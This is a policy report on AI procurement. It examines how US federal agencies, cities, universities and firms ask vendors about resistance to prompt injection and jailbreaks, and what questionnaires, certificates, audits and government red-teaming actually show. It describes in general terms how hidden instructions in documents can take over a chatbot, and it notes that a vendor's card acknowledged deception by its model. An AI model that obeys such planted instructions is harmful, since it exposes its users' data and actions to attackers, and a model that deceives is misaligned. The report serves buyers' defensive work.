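Neither M-25-22 nor M-26-04 contains the words "adversarial", "robustness", "prompt injection" or "jailbreak" (the usual term for a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards). M-25-22 mentions red-teaming once, in a footnote about work the memorandum doesn't cover, such as developing red-teaming methods for general use. M-26-04 repeats that footnote and adds the item about bias.

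A word search of M-25-22 can miss two duties that it takes from other documents. First, an agency's purchasing team must identify risks to nine principles in a 2020 executive order. One is that AI should be safe, secure and resilient, including against adversarial manipulation. They therefore have to consider attacks, but M-25-22 does not tell agencies to ask vendors about them.

Second, an AI system that operates as a federal information system needs an "authorization to operate", a formal security approval that agencies also require for other software. Reviewers could examine prompt injection during that process, but whether they do will depend on the agency, since M-25-22 only refers to the general rules. An agency could approve a system based entirely on conventional protections, such as access controls and encryption, which do not prevent prompt injection.

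### The red-teaming requirement that OMB dropped

OMB had asked for evidence about attacks a few months earlier, in *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), known as M-24-18. The memo had a section on general-purpose generative AI for use across an agency. Contracts for these systems had to require vendors to document their tests before and after deployment, the results of any red-teaming, including by third parties, and what they had done about the problems they found. The documents had to be detailed enough for the agency to understand the basis of the conclusions and, where appropriate and practicable, to reproduce the results.

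OMB's guidance came much closer to requiring robustness, but vendors could still do the red-teaming themselves, and OMB did not ask for an attack success rate or a number of attempts. It encouraged agencies to cover nine categories of risk, from biological weapons information to copyright. The list didn't name prompt injection, though it could have come under data privacy or information security. Agencies could also accept test reports from the government's AI Safety Institute, which would have given them a source other than the vendor.

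Two smaller changes affect how quickly buyers learn about failures. M-24-18 told agencies to require vendors, as far as practicable, to report serious AI incidents, generally within 72 hours. M-25-22 has no equivalent, although separate rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents still apply. M-24-18 also barred contract terms that stopped agencies from disclosing how they tested a system and what they found. M-25-22 protects only "internally disclosing" the vendor's methods and results, which makes it harder for a vendor's other customers to learn what one buyer finds.

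| | M-24-18 (September 2024) | M-25-22 (April 2025) | M-26-04 (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | AI in general, with extra rules for general-purpose generative AI | AI in general, except common commercial products with embedded AI | LLMs, including those inside other software |
| Who produces the evidence | Agency and vendor | Agency, or vendor under close monitoring | Vendor or original developer |
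| Role of red-teaming | Vendors of general-purpose generative AI must document results and fixes | Appears only in an exclusion | Appears in an exclusion and in an optional item about bias |
| Status in December 2026 | Rescinded | In force | In force until 11 December 2027 |

The 2024 requirement was in effect too briefly for anyone to know how well it would have worked. For most purchases, M-24-18 covered solicitations issued from 23 March 2025, and OMB rescinded it 11 days later. M-25-22 then applied only to solicitations issued from 30 September. As written, neither memo covered most AI solicitations issued in the intervening six months.

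### The case for asking less

The White House (2025) presented M-25-22 as a way to remove needless bureaucracy. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes for a growing gap in agencies' adoption of AI. GSA used similar language about the revisions to its AI contract clause, which took effect in October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes a spokesperson saying the agency wanted to "reduce duplicative compliance burdens".

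Faster procurement can also be safer. Anthropic's results suggest that resistance to prompt injection improved a great deal between February and July 2026. An agency that spent those months reviewing paperwork for the older model could have ended up with a weaker system than one that bought the newer model with little review.

Documentation also costs small vendors more in proportion to their sales. A developer can prepare one system card for thousands of customers, while a small integrator has to document a product it may sell to only a few agencies. M-25-22 encourages agencies to look for companies that have never considered selling to the government, and a long list of demands could deter those companies. M-26-04 recognises that resellers can supply only what the original developer is willing to share. This agrees with what vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues.

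To protect trade secrets, OMB also advises agencies not to demand sensitive technical data, such as a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. A competitor or foreign government that obtained the weights could copy the model.

These are good reasons to keep the list short, but they don't explain why attacks aren't on it. A vendor can report an attack success rate without revealing its model's weights, though it may reasonably keep the details of working attacks private. M-26-04 already lists 12 optional items, so one more would have added little delay. Attacks are probably missing because OMB wrote the memorandum to implement an order about truthfulness and ideology, and told agencies to focus extra requests on those principles. An agency could still argue that attacks are relevant to truth-seeking, since hidden instructions can make a model give false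 answers.

### The case against relying on vendors

Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that M-26-04 lets vendors evaluate themselves. Companies can tune their models to popular benchmarks, many of which the AI industry developed, and the government then relies on scores from those who benefit from them. Hickok, whose organisation campaigns for stricter AI rules, also criticises the lack of any standard for what a card must contain. xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. In the card it published later, the company acknowledged deception and political bias but, in Hickok's view, gave no meaningful detail about what it had done to reduce them.

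M-26-04, unlike M-25-22, does not require independent evaluation, as Hickok points out. But OMB describes M-26-04 as a complement to M-25-22, so an agency buying an LLM outright has to follow both. Hickok's criticism is strongest for LLMs embedded in common commercial products, where the duty to test may not apply and the vendor's documents may be all the agency has.

Existing contracts are another gap. Agencies only have to add the new terms to them "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before using an option to extend a contract. xAI signed an 18-month deal in September 2025 to provide Grok for 42 cents per agency, so the deal could run until early 2027 on its original terms. Hickok also quotes a statement from USAi, the government platform that offers agencies several companies' models, that it doesn't "have guardrails beyond those provided by our model providers", so the quality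 of the developers' own protections matters a great deal to its users.

Hickok responds to the argument that documentation is a burden by arguing that AI can threaten people's rights and safety in ways that ordinary software doesn't. More than 20 public procurement professionals whom Hickok interviewed agreed that evaluations should be independent and that vendors should disclose risks before the sale. However, supporting independent evaluation in an interview is easier than paying for it, and the article doesn't describe how Hickok chose the interviewees.

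Leaving decisions to agencies also burdens vendors. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argues that OMB's companion memorandum on the use of AI gives agencies more flexibility but makes consistent implementation harder. If one agency asks for prompt-injection results, another asks about political bias and a third accepts any card, a vendor has little reason to invest in robustness just to satisfy the first. A single standard question about attacks might be less work for vendors than several improvised ones, and would make the answers easier to compare.

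### Advice for other public buyers

All of this concerns US federal purchases. Britain, Australia, the European Union and some US states publish their own guidance, and the EU has model clauses for AI contracts. Readers cannot infer from the federal memoranda how much those governments ask vendors about attacks.

Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals* is meant for public buyers in any country. It goes a little further than the group's one-page guide by telling buyers in open competitions to consider a model's "accuracy, reliability, and robustness, including known failure modes". It also suggests asking how vendors would reduce the risk of misuse. But it doesn't mention red-teaming or deliberate attacks, and a vendor could answer the robustness question by explaining how its system copes with typing errors. The group's suggested scoring criteria include energy use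 and the vendor's experience, but not robustness.

For small purchases and for framework agreements, under which buyers order from suppliers approved in advance, Open Contracting Partnership recommends concentrating on standard compliance and security documents, service levels and costs. It leaves out the item on robustness. The state contracts that Kim and Kesari describe show that these quicker routes are common. A vendor chosen this way may never be asked about robustness unless whoever negotiated the original agreement asked.

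## What vendors answer in questionnaires and what certificates cover

Buyers who do ask about safety usually send the vendor a standard questionnaire. Kuehnert and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on the answers, from a study of the GovAI Coalition's 23-question AI FactSheet. Vendors explained fairly well what their products were for, but most gave little evidence of how well the products worked.

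The coalition has more than 600 public-sector members, mainly US state and local governments. It keeps a searchable registry of completed FactSheets, and vendors that want to join must submit one. The coalition mostly checks that a form is complete and leaves each government to judge the quality of the answers.

### Thirty-nine completed FactSheets

The researchers analysed 39 FactSheets that vendors submitted by October 2025. Two researchers independently scored each one on four subjects, then settled disagreements by discussion. Their rubric, from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, gives 1 for minimal disclosure, 2 for partial and 3 for substantive.

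Vendors did best on intended use, where 16 of the 39 got the top score of 3. On training data, only 7 scored 3, while 10 scored 2 and 22 scored 1. One vendor, whose software detects objects in city streets, scored 1 after writing that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods".

The answers about performance were worse. No vendor scored 3, which required stating the test method and results, who ran the test and when the vendor would test again. Twenty-one FactSheets contained no performance results, and in 18 of those the vendor mentioned a metric without giving a number.

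One vendor scored 1 for writing that its chatbot for office staff "demonstrates high accuracy based on internal validation tests" and customer feedback. Another vendor of an office chatbot reported 79.5 percent precision against a target of 90 percent, but scored only 2 because it didn't describe the test. The second answer is more useful, but it could easily look worse to an evaluator comparing the two. Grossman's prediction that sellers will disclose bad news holds only if evaluators treat an unsupported claim of "high accuracy" as a warning sign.

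None of the vendors that reported an evaluation had used a public dataset, so a buyer couldn't repeat the test or compare two products on the same questions. Vendors can train their systems on public datasets, but with one, the buyer would at least know what the test contained.

The researchers did not count answers about deliberate attacks, and none of the four subjects they scored deals specifically with such attacks. An attack success rate with a documented method would presumably have helped a vendor score 3 for evaluation. No vendor scored 3, so probably none of the 39 FactSheets contained one.

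The sample is small and includes only vendors that chose to join a disclosure scheme. Vendors that did not join may disclose even less. But most vendors expect their written answers to become public, and some may tell a buyer more in private. The scores also involve judgment, because the rubric's designers did not intend it for a form with many separate questions. The researchers worked with the coalition's leaders and attended its meetings, which gave them access to people who seldom talk to academics but made the study less independent.

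### Why vendors leave so much out

Kuehnert and colleagues also interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies, for about 20 hours in total. Vendors worried about public-records laws, which let a competitor request whatever a company sends to a government. "Everything's FOIAed", one said, referring to the US Freedom of Information Act. Another didn't want to describe the company's methods because "that's our edge". Vendors that build on another company's model also lacked information about that model.

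These are good reasons for withholding some things. A vendor's standing instructions to its chatbot may be valuable to a rival, and an integrator can't describe training data it has never seen. But these reasons don't explain the missing performance results very well. A vendor can publish an accuracy figure and a short description of the test without revealing how it built the product. It can also test its own chatbot without the model developer's help.

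Marketing may explain more. Because the registry is public, some vendors treated the FactSheet as an advertisement, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" that saw it. Another vendor answered the question about performance with a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". Some buyers want answers like this. A city finance specialist told the researchers, "I don't care about the programming", and wanted to know how the product would solve the city's problem.

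### The form as the start of a conversation

Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the FactSheet works better as the start of a conversation than as an assessment. They advise the coalition not to base a quality certificate on FactSheets alone, and local governments not to expect a rigorous technical evaluation from them. Vague answers can still prompt good questions. If a vendor writes, for example, that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process", the city can ask who the reviewers are and what they check.

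A privacy specialist at one city said a vendor gave an honest, imperfect answer because it "felt safe in the relationship with us." TechBetter's *New research*, a summary by one of the study's co-authors, advises judging a FactSheet by whether it is informative enough to start a useful conversation. Vendors would then disclose more as the relationship grows.

This is a realistic account of what the form can do, but a buyer has the most bargaining power before it signs, when the relationship has barely begun. Private disclosure also removes some of the competitive pressure in Grossman's model. Cities that buy small tools with a purchasing card may never have the conversation.

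The researchers recommend combining conversation with independent audits, pilots and system tests, not using it as a substitute for testing. If a conversation led the vendor to let the city's security team attack the permit chatbot, the city would learn more than it could from any written answer.

### What universities and companies ask

Other buyers have tried to get better answers by changing the form. Purdue University's *AI Use Case Vendor Questionnaire* (2026) includes examples of weak and strong responses. In the weak one, the vendor claims to have "removed bias from the model" through a common training method. In a strong one, the vendor says that the model is GPT-4, that the system can search about 500 internal documents, and that it trains on no student data. Examples like these are easy for a buyer to add and make evasive answers easier to spot. But the strong answer describes the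 system's parts and does not show how the system behaves under attack. Purdue mentions red-teaming as a way to identify bias, much as OMB does in M-26-04.

The American Civil Liberties Union, a non-profit that buys software, asks vendors to complete its *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* (2025) only if their product has generative AI features that the buyer can't fully disable. This rule would cover many of the office packages with built-in assistants that OMB may exempt from testing.

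Two widely available questionnaires cover security in more depth. One is EDUCAUSE's *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* (HECVAT), which is shared among colleges and universities. The University of Massachusetts requires a completed HECVAT from every supplier of AI products. The questionnaire has 321 questions, 32 of them about AI, according to *HECVAT 4.0* (2025), a guide from SaltyCloud, which sells software for managing these assessments.

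Companies more often encounter the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026). The Alliance, an industry non-profit, bases the questionnaire on a list of security measures, or controls. Version 1.0.3 of that list had 243 controls, according to Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3*. At least three controls in the current version deal directly with deliberate attacks on a model.

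The table lists the main items on attacks in both questionnaires. The AI-CAIQ answers are based on what *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) tells auditors to look for, and the HECVAT answers are based on SaltyCloud's summary.

| Questionnaire | Subject of the item | An answer that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| AI-CAIQ | Assessing the attacks that threaten each model | Yes, with a ranked list of threats and records of red-team exercises |
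| AI-CAIQ | Hardening the model against those attacks | Yes, with a description of the defences and test results |
| AI-CAIQ | Filtering inputs that resemble attacks | Yes, with documented filters and regular red-teaming |
| HECVAT, all AI products | Detecting abnormal or harmful inputs | Yes, with an explanation of how the system does it |
| HECVAT, machine learning | Training the model on examples of attacks, and other defences | Yes, with a description of the defences |
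| HECVAT, large language models | Limiting what the model and its tools can do | Yes, with the permissions and the actions that need human approval |

A vendor could give all of these answers truthfully and still sell a system that is vulnerable to attack. Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.6 against prompt injection, added safeguards and published the results, so it could probably have answered yes to the AI-CAIQ items on assessing and hardening, just as a developer whose model almost never failed would. Yet a persistent attacker could often succeed against Opus 4.6 when the model was operating a computer.

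An auditor following the Alliance's guidelines would learn more than someone who reads only the "yes" answer, because the auditor would review the results of hardening tests and check that the defences work. But for these controls the guidelines set no maximum attack success rate and no minimum number of attempts, so auditors have to decide what "effectively mitigate" means.

HECVAT's items on large language models are probably the most useful in the table. They cover the configuration a university will run, which the integrator knows and the developer doesn't. If a chatbot can't open applicants' files, or a person must approve every message it sends, hidden instructions can do much less damage even when the model follows them. Universities can change the weight of each question or treat some answers as non-negotiable, so they can reward such limits.

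Many financial companies and other large buyers use the Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire, or SIG, from the membership organisation Shared Assessments. Glacis, a company that markets AI assurance, reports that the SIG has more than 600 questions in 21 risk categories and gained a section on AI in 2024. Shared Assessments licenses the SIG to paying users, and there seems to be no public count of its questions about attacks.

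The *AI Assurance Questionnaire v4.3* from CDDO, the British government's digital office, has 146 questions for AI projects. Eight come under security and privacy, and four apply specifically to generative AI.

There appears to be no study of completed SIGs, HECVATs or AI-CAIQs comparable to the one on FactSheets. Researchers would have trouble collecting HECVATs, because vendors and universities have exchanged them directly since the shared index closed in July 2025. Without such a study, it's unclear whether companies get better answers than cities do. They may, because confidentiality agreements can reduce vendors' fear of public-records requests.

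### How questionnaire answers become a badge

Vendors can publish their AI-CAIQ answers in the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR registry, which buyers can search. The basic listing, Level 1, is a self-assessment without an outside audit. Vendors can also have an AI tool grade their answers, and those that pass receive a badge called "Valid-AI-ted". According to the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), the answers are judged on completeness, clarity and governance maturity. The tool doesn't test the product against attacks, so a vendor with a fragile system could earn the badge if its written answers are strong.

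A vendor can also answer "YES" in the questionnaire for an unfinished control. *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025) allows this answer when a control has minor gaps, provided the vendor documents them and sets a date for closing them. This probably makes vendors more honest about their gaps, but a buyer who only counts the "YES" answers will miss them.

When the Alliance launched Level 2 in November 2025, vendors needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a completed AI-CAIQ and a score from the AI tool to reach it. The only outside auditor involved was the one that had issued the ISO certificate. Zendesk, which along with Microsoft was the first to reach Level 2, tells customers that the level requires a "comprehensive, independent third-party audit" of AI security, governance and risk management.

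This overstates what the original Level 2 involved, although Zendesk may have meant a later version. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, Level 2 now includes an independent assessment. A buyer who sees "Level 2" therefore has to find out which version the vendor passed.

Listings can also go out of date. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu* (2024) contains a self-assessment from June 2025 that follows the Alliance's general cloud questionnaire. The registry later marked it "deprecated" because OpenAI had not updated it in time. The Alliance warns that this doesn't necessarily mean the company has stopped complying.

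### What SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 examine

Prediction Guard, an AI company, tells buyers that SOC 2 auditors use five criteria: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is required.

The vendor describes its service and the controls that protect it, and an independent accounting firm examines those controls. For a Type I report, the firm assesses whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. For a Type II report, it also tests whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year. If the vendor says it removes former employees' access within a day, for example, the firm might pick 25 people who left and check when each lost access. The firm then gives an opinion and lists any exceptions it found.

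A clean SOC 2 Type II report is good evidence that the permit chatbot's vendor controls access to its servers. But the auditor isn't generally required to test how the chatbot responds to instructions hidden in a building plan. The report may also exclude the controls of companies the vendor relies on, such as the model's developer, and the auditor doesn't test controls that are excluded.

ISO/IEC 42001 is about AI, so buyers can more easily mistake a certificate for a finding about a model. The international standard covers an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation governs its AI. The organisation decides which activities the certificate will cover, assesses their risks and effects on people, and chooses controls. It then does an internal audit and a management review. A certification body first reads the documents.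 In a second stage, it interviews staff and samples records to check whether staff follow the system. Certificates normally last three years, with a smaller audit each year.

Suppose the integrator's policy is to test its chatbot for prompt injection before every major release. The auditor finds a record of a test for each release. In the latest test, 30 of 100 attacks succeeded, and a manager accepted the risk because the chatbot could read only public web pages. The integrator followed its procedure, so it could keep its certificate. The manager's decision may have been right, but the city would be making a serious mistake if it relied on the certificate after connecting the chatbot to applicants' files.

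An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages AI, so a buyer can learn little from it about a particular model. The Cloud Security Alliance writes that the standard demonstrates that "the management system exists". According to the Alliance, Anthropic had posted its certificate in the registry by the time STAR for AI launched in October 2025. Anthropic's own results show that Claude Opus 5 resists prompt injection much better than Opus 4.6, but a buyer couldn't have learned that from the certificate.

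Process certificates are still useful, since a company with a working test routine is more likely to test the next version of its product. They could also be evidence of robustness if companies that manage AI well tend to build systems that resist attack. That is plausible, but no one seems to have published a comparison of attack results for certified and uncertified vendors. Edelman found that sites with a privacy seal were less trustworthy than sites without one, which is a reason not to assume that certified vendors' systems resist attack better.

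Some certificates deal specifically with threats to AI systems. The *AI Security Assessment and Certification Specification* from HITRUST, a security-certification company, lists 13 such threats, including prompt injection, and up to 44 requirements. A buyer learns from the certificate that an assessor examined safeguards chosen with these threats in mind, but would still have to ask for test results to learn how often attacks get past those safeguards.

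### Testing by a government institute

Buyers may give even more weight to testing by a government. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models, often before release and with the developer's cooperation. Its researchers look for ways around a model's safeguards, examine other serious risks, and share their findings with the developer, which decides what to fix and when to release the model. This process doesn't produce an approval that a buyer could rely on. The institute wrote in 2024 that it was not a regulator and did not aim to designate any system as safe.

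"Tested by AISI" doesn't mean a model did well. Red-teamers may have found serious weaknesses, and the developer may have fixed only some of them. The red-teamers may also have tested an earlier version, or one with fewer safeguards than the released product, so the results could make the product look worse than it is.

Even an excellent result would apply only to what the institute tested. The business magazine Raconteur points out that AISI doesn't assess how a model will affect a particular organisation or advise it on safe deployment. If the permit chatbot's integrator adds a tool that sends email, the tool creates a way to leak data that may not have existed when the institute tested the model.

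Yet the same article says that AISI can provide a "trusted vendor" stamp. It compares AISI to a body that sets safety standards for power tools, whose users are still responsible if they drill into a live cable. The analogy is right about the buyer's responsibility but suggests that the tool itself has passed a safety test. The article gives no examples of buyers who treated a test as approval, and there appears to be no survey of how common this mistake is.

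Government tests can also help buyers because institute researchers have more expertise and better access than almost any customer. An attack success rate they published would be more credible than the developer's own figure, but the buyer needs the result and the test conditions, not just the institute's name.

### What independent assurance would add

*Third-Party AI Assurance Evidence* (2026), a guide for buyers from the security consultancy RockCyber, describes two research proposals for outside assessment. One is a prototype from FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. An assessor charts who is responsible for what at each stage of an AI system's life, then interviews those people about whether they did it. The assessor grades the process and its outcomes against best practice and writes a report from a standard template.

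The prototype's designers classify ISO/IEC 42001 and model cards as tools for an organisation's internal use. They argue that internal processes can't establish trustworthiness the way an outside assessor can. This seems slightly unfair to ISO/IEC 42001, since an outside body issues the certificate. But that body checks the company against a system the company largely designed, whereas the prototype also has the assessor grade the results.

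The other proposal sets out four levels of assurance for audits of the most advanced AI developers. It recommends the lowest level, an assessment lasting a few weeks, as a baseline. The highest level would involve continuous verification that works even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The proposal describes the top two levels as infeasible for now. RockCyber expects almost no ordinary vendor to have strong evidence of this kind today.

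RockCyber also warns buyers that a vendor offering a test of a single model or endpoint may have picked the one that looks best. That is good advice for a bank choosing a long-term supplier, because the bank needs to know how the company will handle future models. But for a city buying one chatbot, a narrow attack test may be the most useful evidence available, as long as the tester used the city's configuration. An assessment of the whole organisation, even a more rigorous one, might not include that result.

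Either kind of evidence can go out of date quickly. Switching on a new tool or relaxing a filter can change how easily someone can misuse a system, so RockCyber tells buyers to ask when the underlying tests took place instead of relying on the certificate's date. If a vendor has no independent evidence, RockCyber suggests that buyers interview its engineers and managers, then record what remains unknown as an accepted risk, with a named person responsible for it and a list of events that would trigger a new assessment.

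## How buyers interpret vendor answers: interviews, audits and surveys

In the seven US cities that Johnson and colleagues studied, employees often couldn't tell whether a vendor's answers were good enough, and some who could had no power to stop the purchase. For many products, nobody asked the vendor anything because the price was too low to trigger a review.

The researchers recorded 23 hours of interviews, mostly with IT and innovation staff. The 19 interviews can reveal why people accepted or rejected a vendor's answer, but not how common each reason is. More than half of the interviewees worked in cities with over 500,000 residents. Staff in smaller cities felt less prepared, so the typical American city probably does worse. The researchers didn't interview vendors, so every account of an uncooperative vendor comes from the customer.

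### Purchases too cheap to review

A procurement director told the researchers that the spending limits below which employees can buy without competitive bidding exist to "triage risk", on the assumption that the most expensive projects are the riskiest. Price is a poor guide to the risks of AI, though it may be a reasonable one for building work. In another city, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have exposed residents' information and confidential government business to its vendor.

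Departments in that city can spend up to a five-figure limit without any central check. (The researchers withheld the exact figure to protect the city's identity.) An IT director there said the city could do little to control, or even see, what departments bought below that limit.

AI can also reach a city's staff in other ways that avoid the questions and contract terms of a full competition.

| How the AI arrives | What the city skips | Terms the city gets |
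|---|---|---|
| Free, donated or below the spending limit | Competition, negotiation and sometimes all review | The vendor's standard terms |
| Through another government's contract | Competition and often negotiation | Whatever the other government agreed |
| As a new feature in software the city already uses | A new decision to buy | Those of the existing contract |

When a city uses another government's contract, it gets terms negotiated for that government's configuration. If the city connects the same product to more sensitive files, it takes on more risk under the same terms. The contract may still look safe because somebody negotiated it.

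AI features that vendors add to software a city already depends on are harder to avoid, and six interviewees described trouble switching them off. One city stopped paying for Zoom because staff were uncomfortable with its AI notetaker, but a city can't give up its email or office software as easily.

*Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of vendor-controlled software that universities use to identify struggling students, describes similar ways of bypassing review across the public sector. It also shows what a buyer can lose by accepting a vendor's terms. The vendor knew how the model worked and the university knew its students, but their contract prevented each from using what the other knew.

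Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most of their AI outside formal competition. They may well be right, but interviews can't establish what share is acquired that way, and IT staff can't count purchases they don't see.

Some cities have found ways to catch these purchases. One sends anything that involves a vendor, even a gift, through a central review. Three have set up a separate AI review, run by IT staff, which can cover free tools as well as expensive ones. This separate review works only if someone tells the reviewers about the tool. An analyst whose city had built the review into its existing purchasing system was "pretty confident" of catching any AI, but few other cities had such a centralised system.

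### Numbers that buyers can't judge

Reviewing a vendor's answers achieves little if the reviewer can't interpret them. One privacy specialist, whose city did ask vendors about performance, gave the example of R-squared, a common measure of how closely a model's predictions match actual outcomes. "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?" she asked.

R-squared can be hard for buyers to interpret, as an invented example shows. Suppose a vendor's software predicts how many days each permit will take, and is typically wrong by 13 days. In a city where processing times typically differ from the average by 20 days, its R-squared would be about 0.6. In a city where they differ by 40 days, it would be about 0.9 with the same error. A vendor that had tested its software in the second city could truthfully quote 0.9 to the first. A buyer who understood this would still have to decide whether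 a 13-day error was acceptable. It might be acceptable for planning staff rotas but not for promising applicants a date.

Several interviewees wanted clear guidance on what accuracy or error rate to accept. Groups that promote better AI procurement have deliberately left this to each city, because cities differ in how much risk they will tolerate. That reason is fair, but it doesn't help a city without technical staff. Such a city also can't easily compare vendors, because there are no standard test datasets for government uses. Some interviewees hoped an outside certification programme would vet products for them, but this would help only if the certifiers tested the products themselves.

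An attack success rate would be at least as hard to judge, since the tolerable rate depends on what the system can read and do. The interviewees don't seem to have asked for one. Their IT reviewers checked software for protection against data breaches, but none of the purchases that Johnson and colleagues describe depended on whether a model resisted attack. The interviewers asked about risks without steering people towards particular ones, so these employees probably weren't thinking much about attacks on AI models in early 2024, though that may have changed since.

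### Who can refuse a vendor

In one medium-sized city, a vendor told an official whom the researchers call Rebecca that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary". The city's policy required an AI review before approval and treated this answer as unacceptable, so Rebecca turned the product down. Even a small city could adopt this rule, because applying it doesn't require judging any numbers.

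Rebecca acted like the buyers in Grossman's model, who count a seller's silence against the seller. Reviewers in some other cities could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor hadn't met the city's standards, so those vendors lost nothing by withholding information.

Vendors refused many kinds of request, often citing intellectual property. Some interviewees couldn't find out how accurate a model was for different demographic groups, or whether the vendor would train its models on the city's data. A refusal doesn't always mean that the results are bad, since vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they worried about public-records laws. A reviewer who can block the purchase can more easily insist on seeing the results privately.

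Vendors that admit weaknesses don't always lose the sale. One vendor told a city about the limits of its autonomous drones, and the city wrote its rules to keep the drones out of places where they would be inaccurate.

Buyers are used to rejecting products over price. Four employees described deciding against AI systems that cost too much. This could disadvantage robust products if they cost more than fragile ones.

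A city has less power to refuse after it has signed, and nobody may be checking the system. One city's AI gunshot-detection vendor supplied neither performance results nor advice on how to measure performance, so staff devised their own measures. Four interviewees, all working in cities with more than 500,000 residents, said their cities evaluated models themselves. Seven thought the vendor should be responsible for monitoring and audits. The vendor may have more expertise, but some interviewees recognised that it also has a reason not to report bad results.

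### What GAO found in federal contracts

GAO found many of the same problems at federal agencies, which have more money and staff than cities. Its auditors examined 13 AI acquisitions at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs (VA) and at the General Services Administration (GSA). They interviewed officials and read 44 contracts and agreements, so they could check some of what the officials said against documents.

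The auditors chose the 13 acquisitions for variety, so their findings don't give rates for the whole government. The audit also can't show whether the testing duties in OMB's M-25-22 work, because agencies awarded all 44 contracts and agreements between September 2018 and February 2025, before OMB introduced those duties.

Officials at all four agencies, and at the Department of Commerce, said they had limited access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. Staff at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the government's cyber-defence agency, rely on experts to oversee the vendor of a system that detects unusual network activity. Even they had trouble getting data scientists and cybersecurity specialists, and reported delays as a result. A housing or benefits agency is unlikely to find it easier to hire people who can judge a vendor's claims about attacks.

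All five agencies also struggled to decide how to test AI before and after the award. Officials at several agencies worried that models' performance would deteriorate over time. GSA repeatedly runs the same tests on the leading models on its USAi platform, partly to find out whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. GAO says these tests measure performance and reliability, but doesn't say whether any involve attacks.

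Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gave up post-award testing when they used an existing contract to buy generative AI. The system was meant to help communities write plans for reducing damage from future disasters. The officials' concern about missing deadlines was realistic, since senior VA officials told GAO that an ordinary federal contract can take two years to award. FEMA had retired the system by February 2026. GAO doesn't say why, so the case doesn't show that the missing tests caused a failure.

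The Pentagon's Maven programme, which uses AI to find potential targets in images, shows that buyers can learn from such mistakes. The Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted the technology quickly. Officials found that they couldn't hold vendors to weekly deliverables that weren't in the contracts, and have since been adding metrics and performance requirements. They also reported giving several vendors small contracts and testing their products before making larger purchases. This is close to the expert buying that could repair a market where quality is hard to judge, but few buyers can afford to pay several vendors for a trial.

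### Lessons that agencies didn't record

None of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its AI purchases. Officials said their departments' policies didn't require it, and GAO confirmed this by reading the policies.

- VA tried a system that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts. It dropped the system in January 2023 because the improvement over existing tools didn't justify the extra cost. Officials didn't document what they had learned, although VA has several other AI projects for preventing suicide.
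- FEMA used AI to assess damage to buildings from aerial images. Officials found that the model struggled to distinguish between types of dwelling, and expected more errors in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but kept no record of this feedback, and FEMA went on to use the vendor for another 12 months. It had retired this system too by February 2026.

Neither case involved an attack, but both matter for the theory that reputation keeps vendors honest. That theory depends on buyers hearing about each other's discoveries. Officials at every agency in the audit said they had to work out how to buy AI on their own. If one agency found that hidden instructions could take over its chatbot, the next agency to buy the same product might never hear about it.

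All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to start collecting lessons, and the Department of Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026.

### What companies check

Companies might do better than public agencies, since some employ engineers who can run their own tests. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people in the United States who had used AI benchmarks at work or decided against using them. A low score could stop them from deploying a model, but a high score didn't guarantee that they would. Those working on products or policy often found public benchmarks too different from how they would use a model, so they wrote their own tests or evaluated models in other ways.

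These practitioners seem to use headline scores as a first filter, which is more sensible than buying the model with the highest score. This is similar to setting a minimum accuracy and giving no credit for exceeding it. But a robust model that scores below the minimum never reaches the company's own tests, and those tests favour robustness only if they include attacks. The interviewees included research scientists, doctoral students and machine-learning engineers, who probably understand benchmarks much better than a typical purchasing department does.

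*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, suggests that British financial firms depend heavily on what vendors tell them. When the regulators published it in October, Jakubowski (2026) reported in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* that firms were adopting more AI but making limited use of it for autonomous trading.

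Third parties are involved in 53 percent of UK financial firms' most important AI systems, according to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). Only 24 percent of firms said they understood these third-party systems in depth, and 81 percent relied mainly on vendors' assurances, according to *英国央行调查：80%金融机构已用AI智能体，仅2%赋予高自主权* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news article that draws on the *Financial Times*. These assurances may concern safety or security, because the Chinese word used in the article can mean either.

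The two percentages add up to more than 100, so if they describe the same group of firms, at least a fifth of those that claimed a deep understanding still relied mainly on the vendor's assurances.

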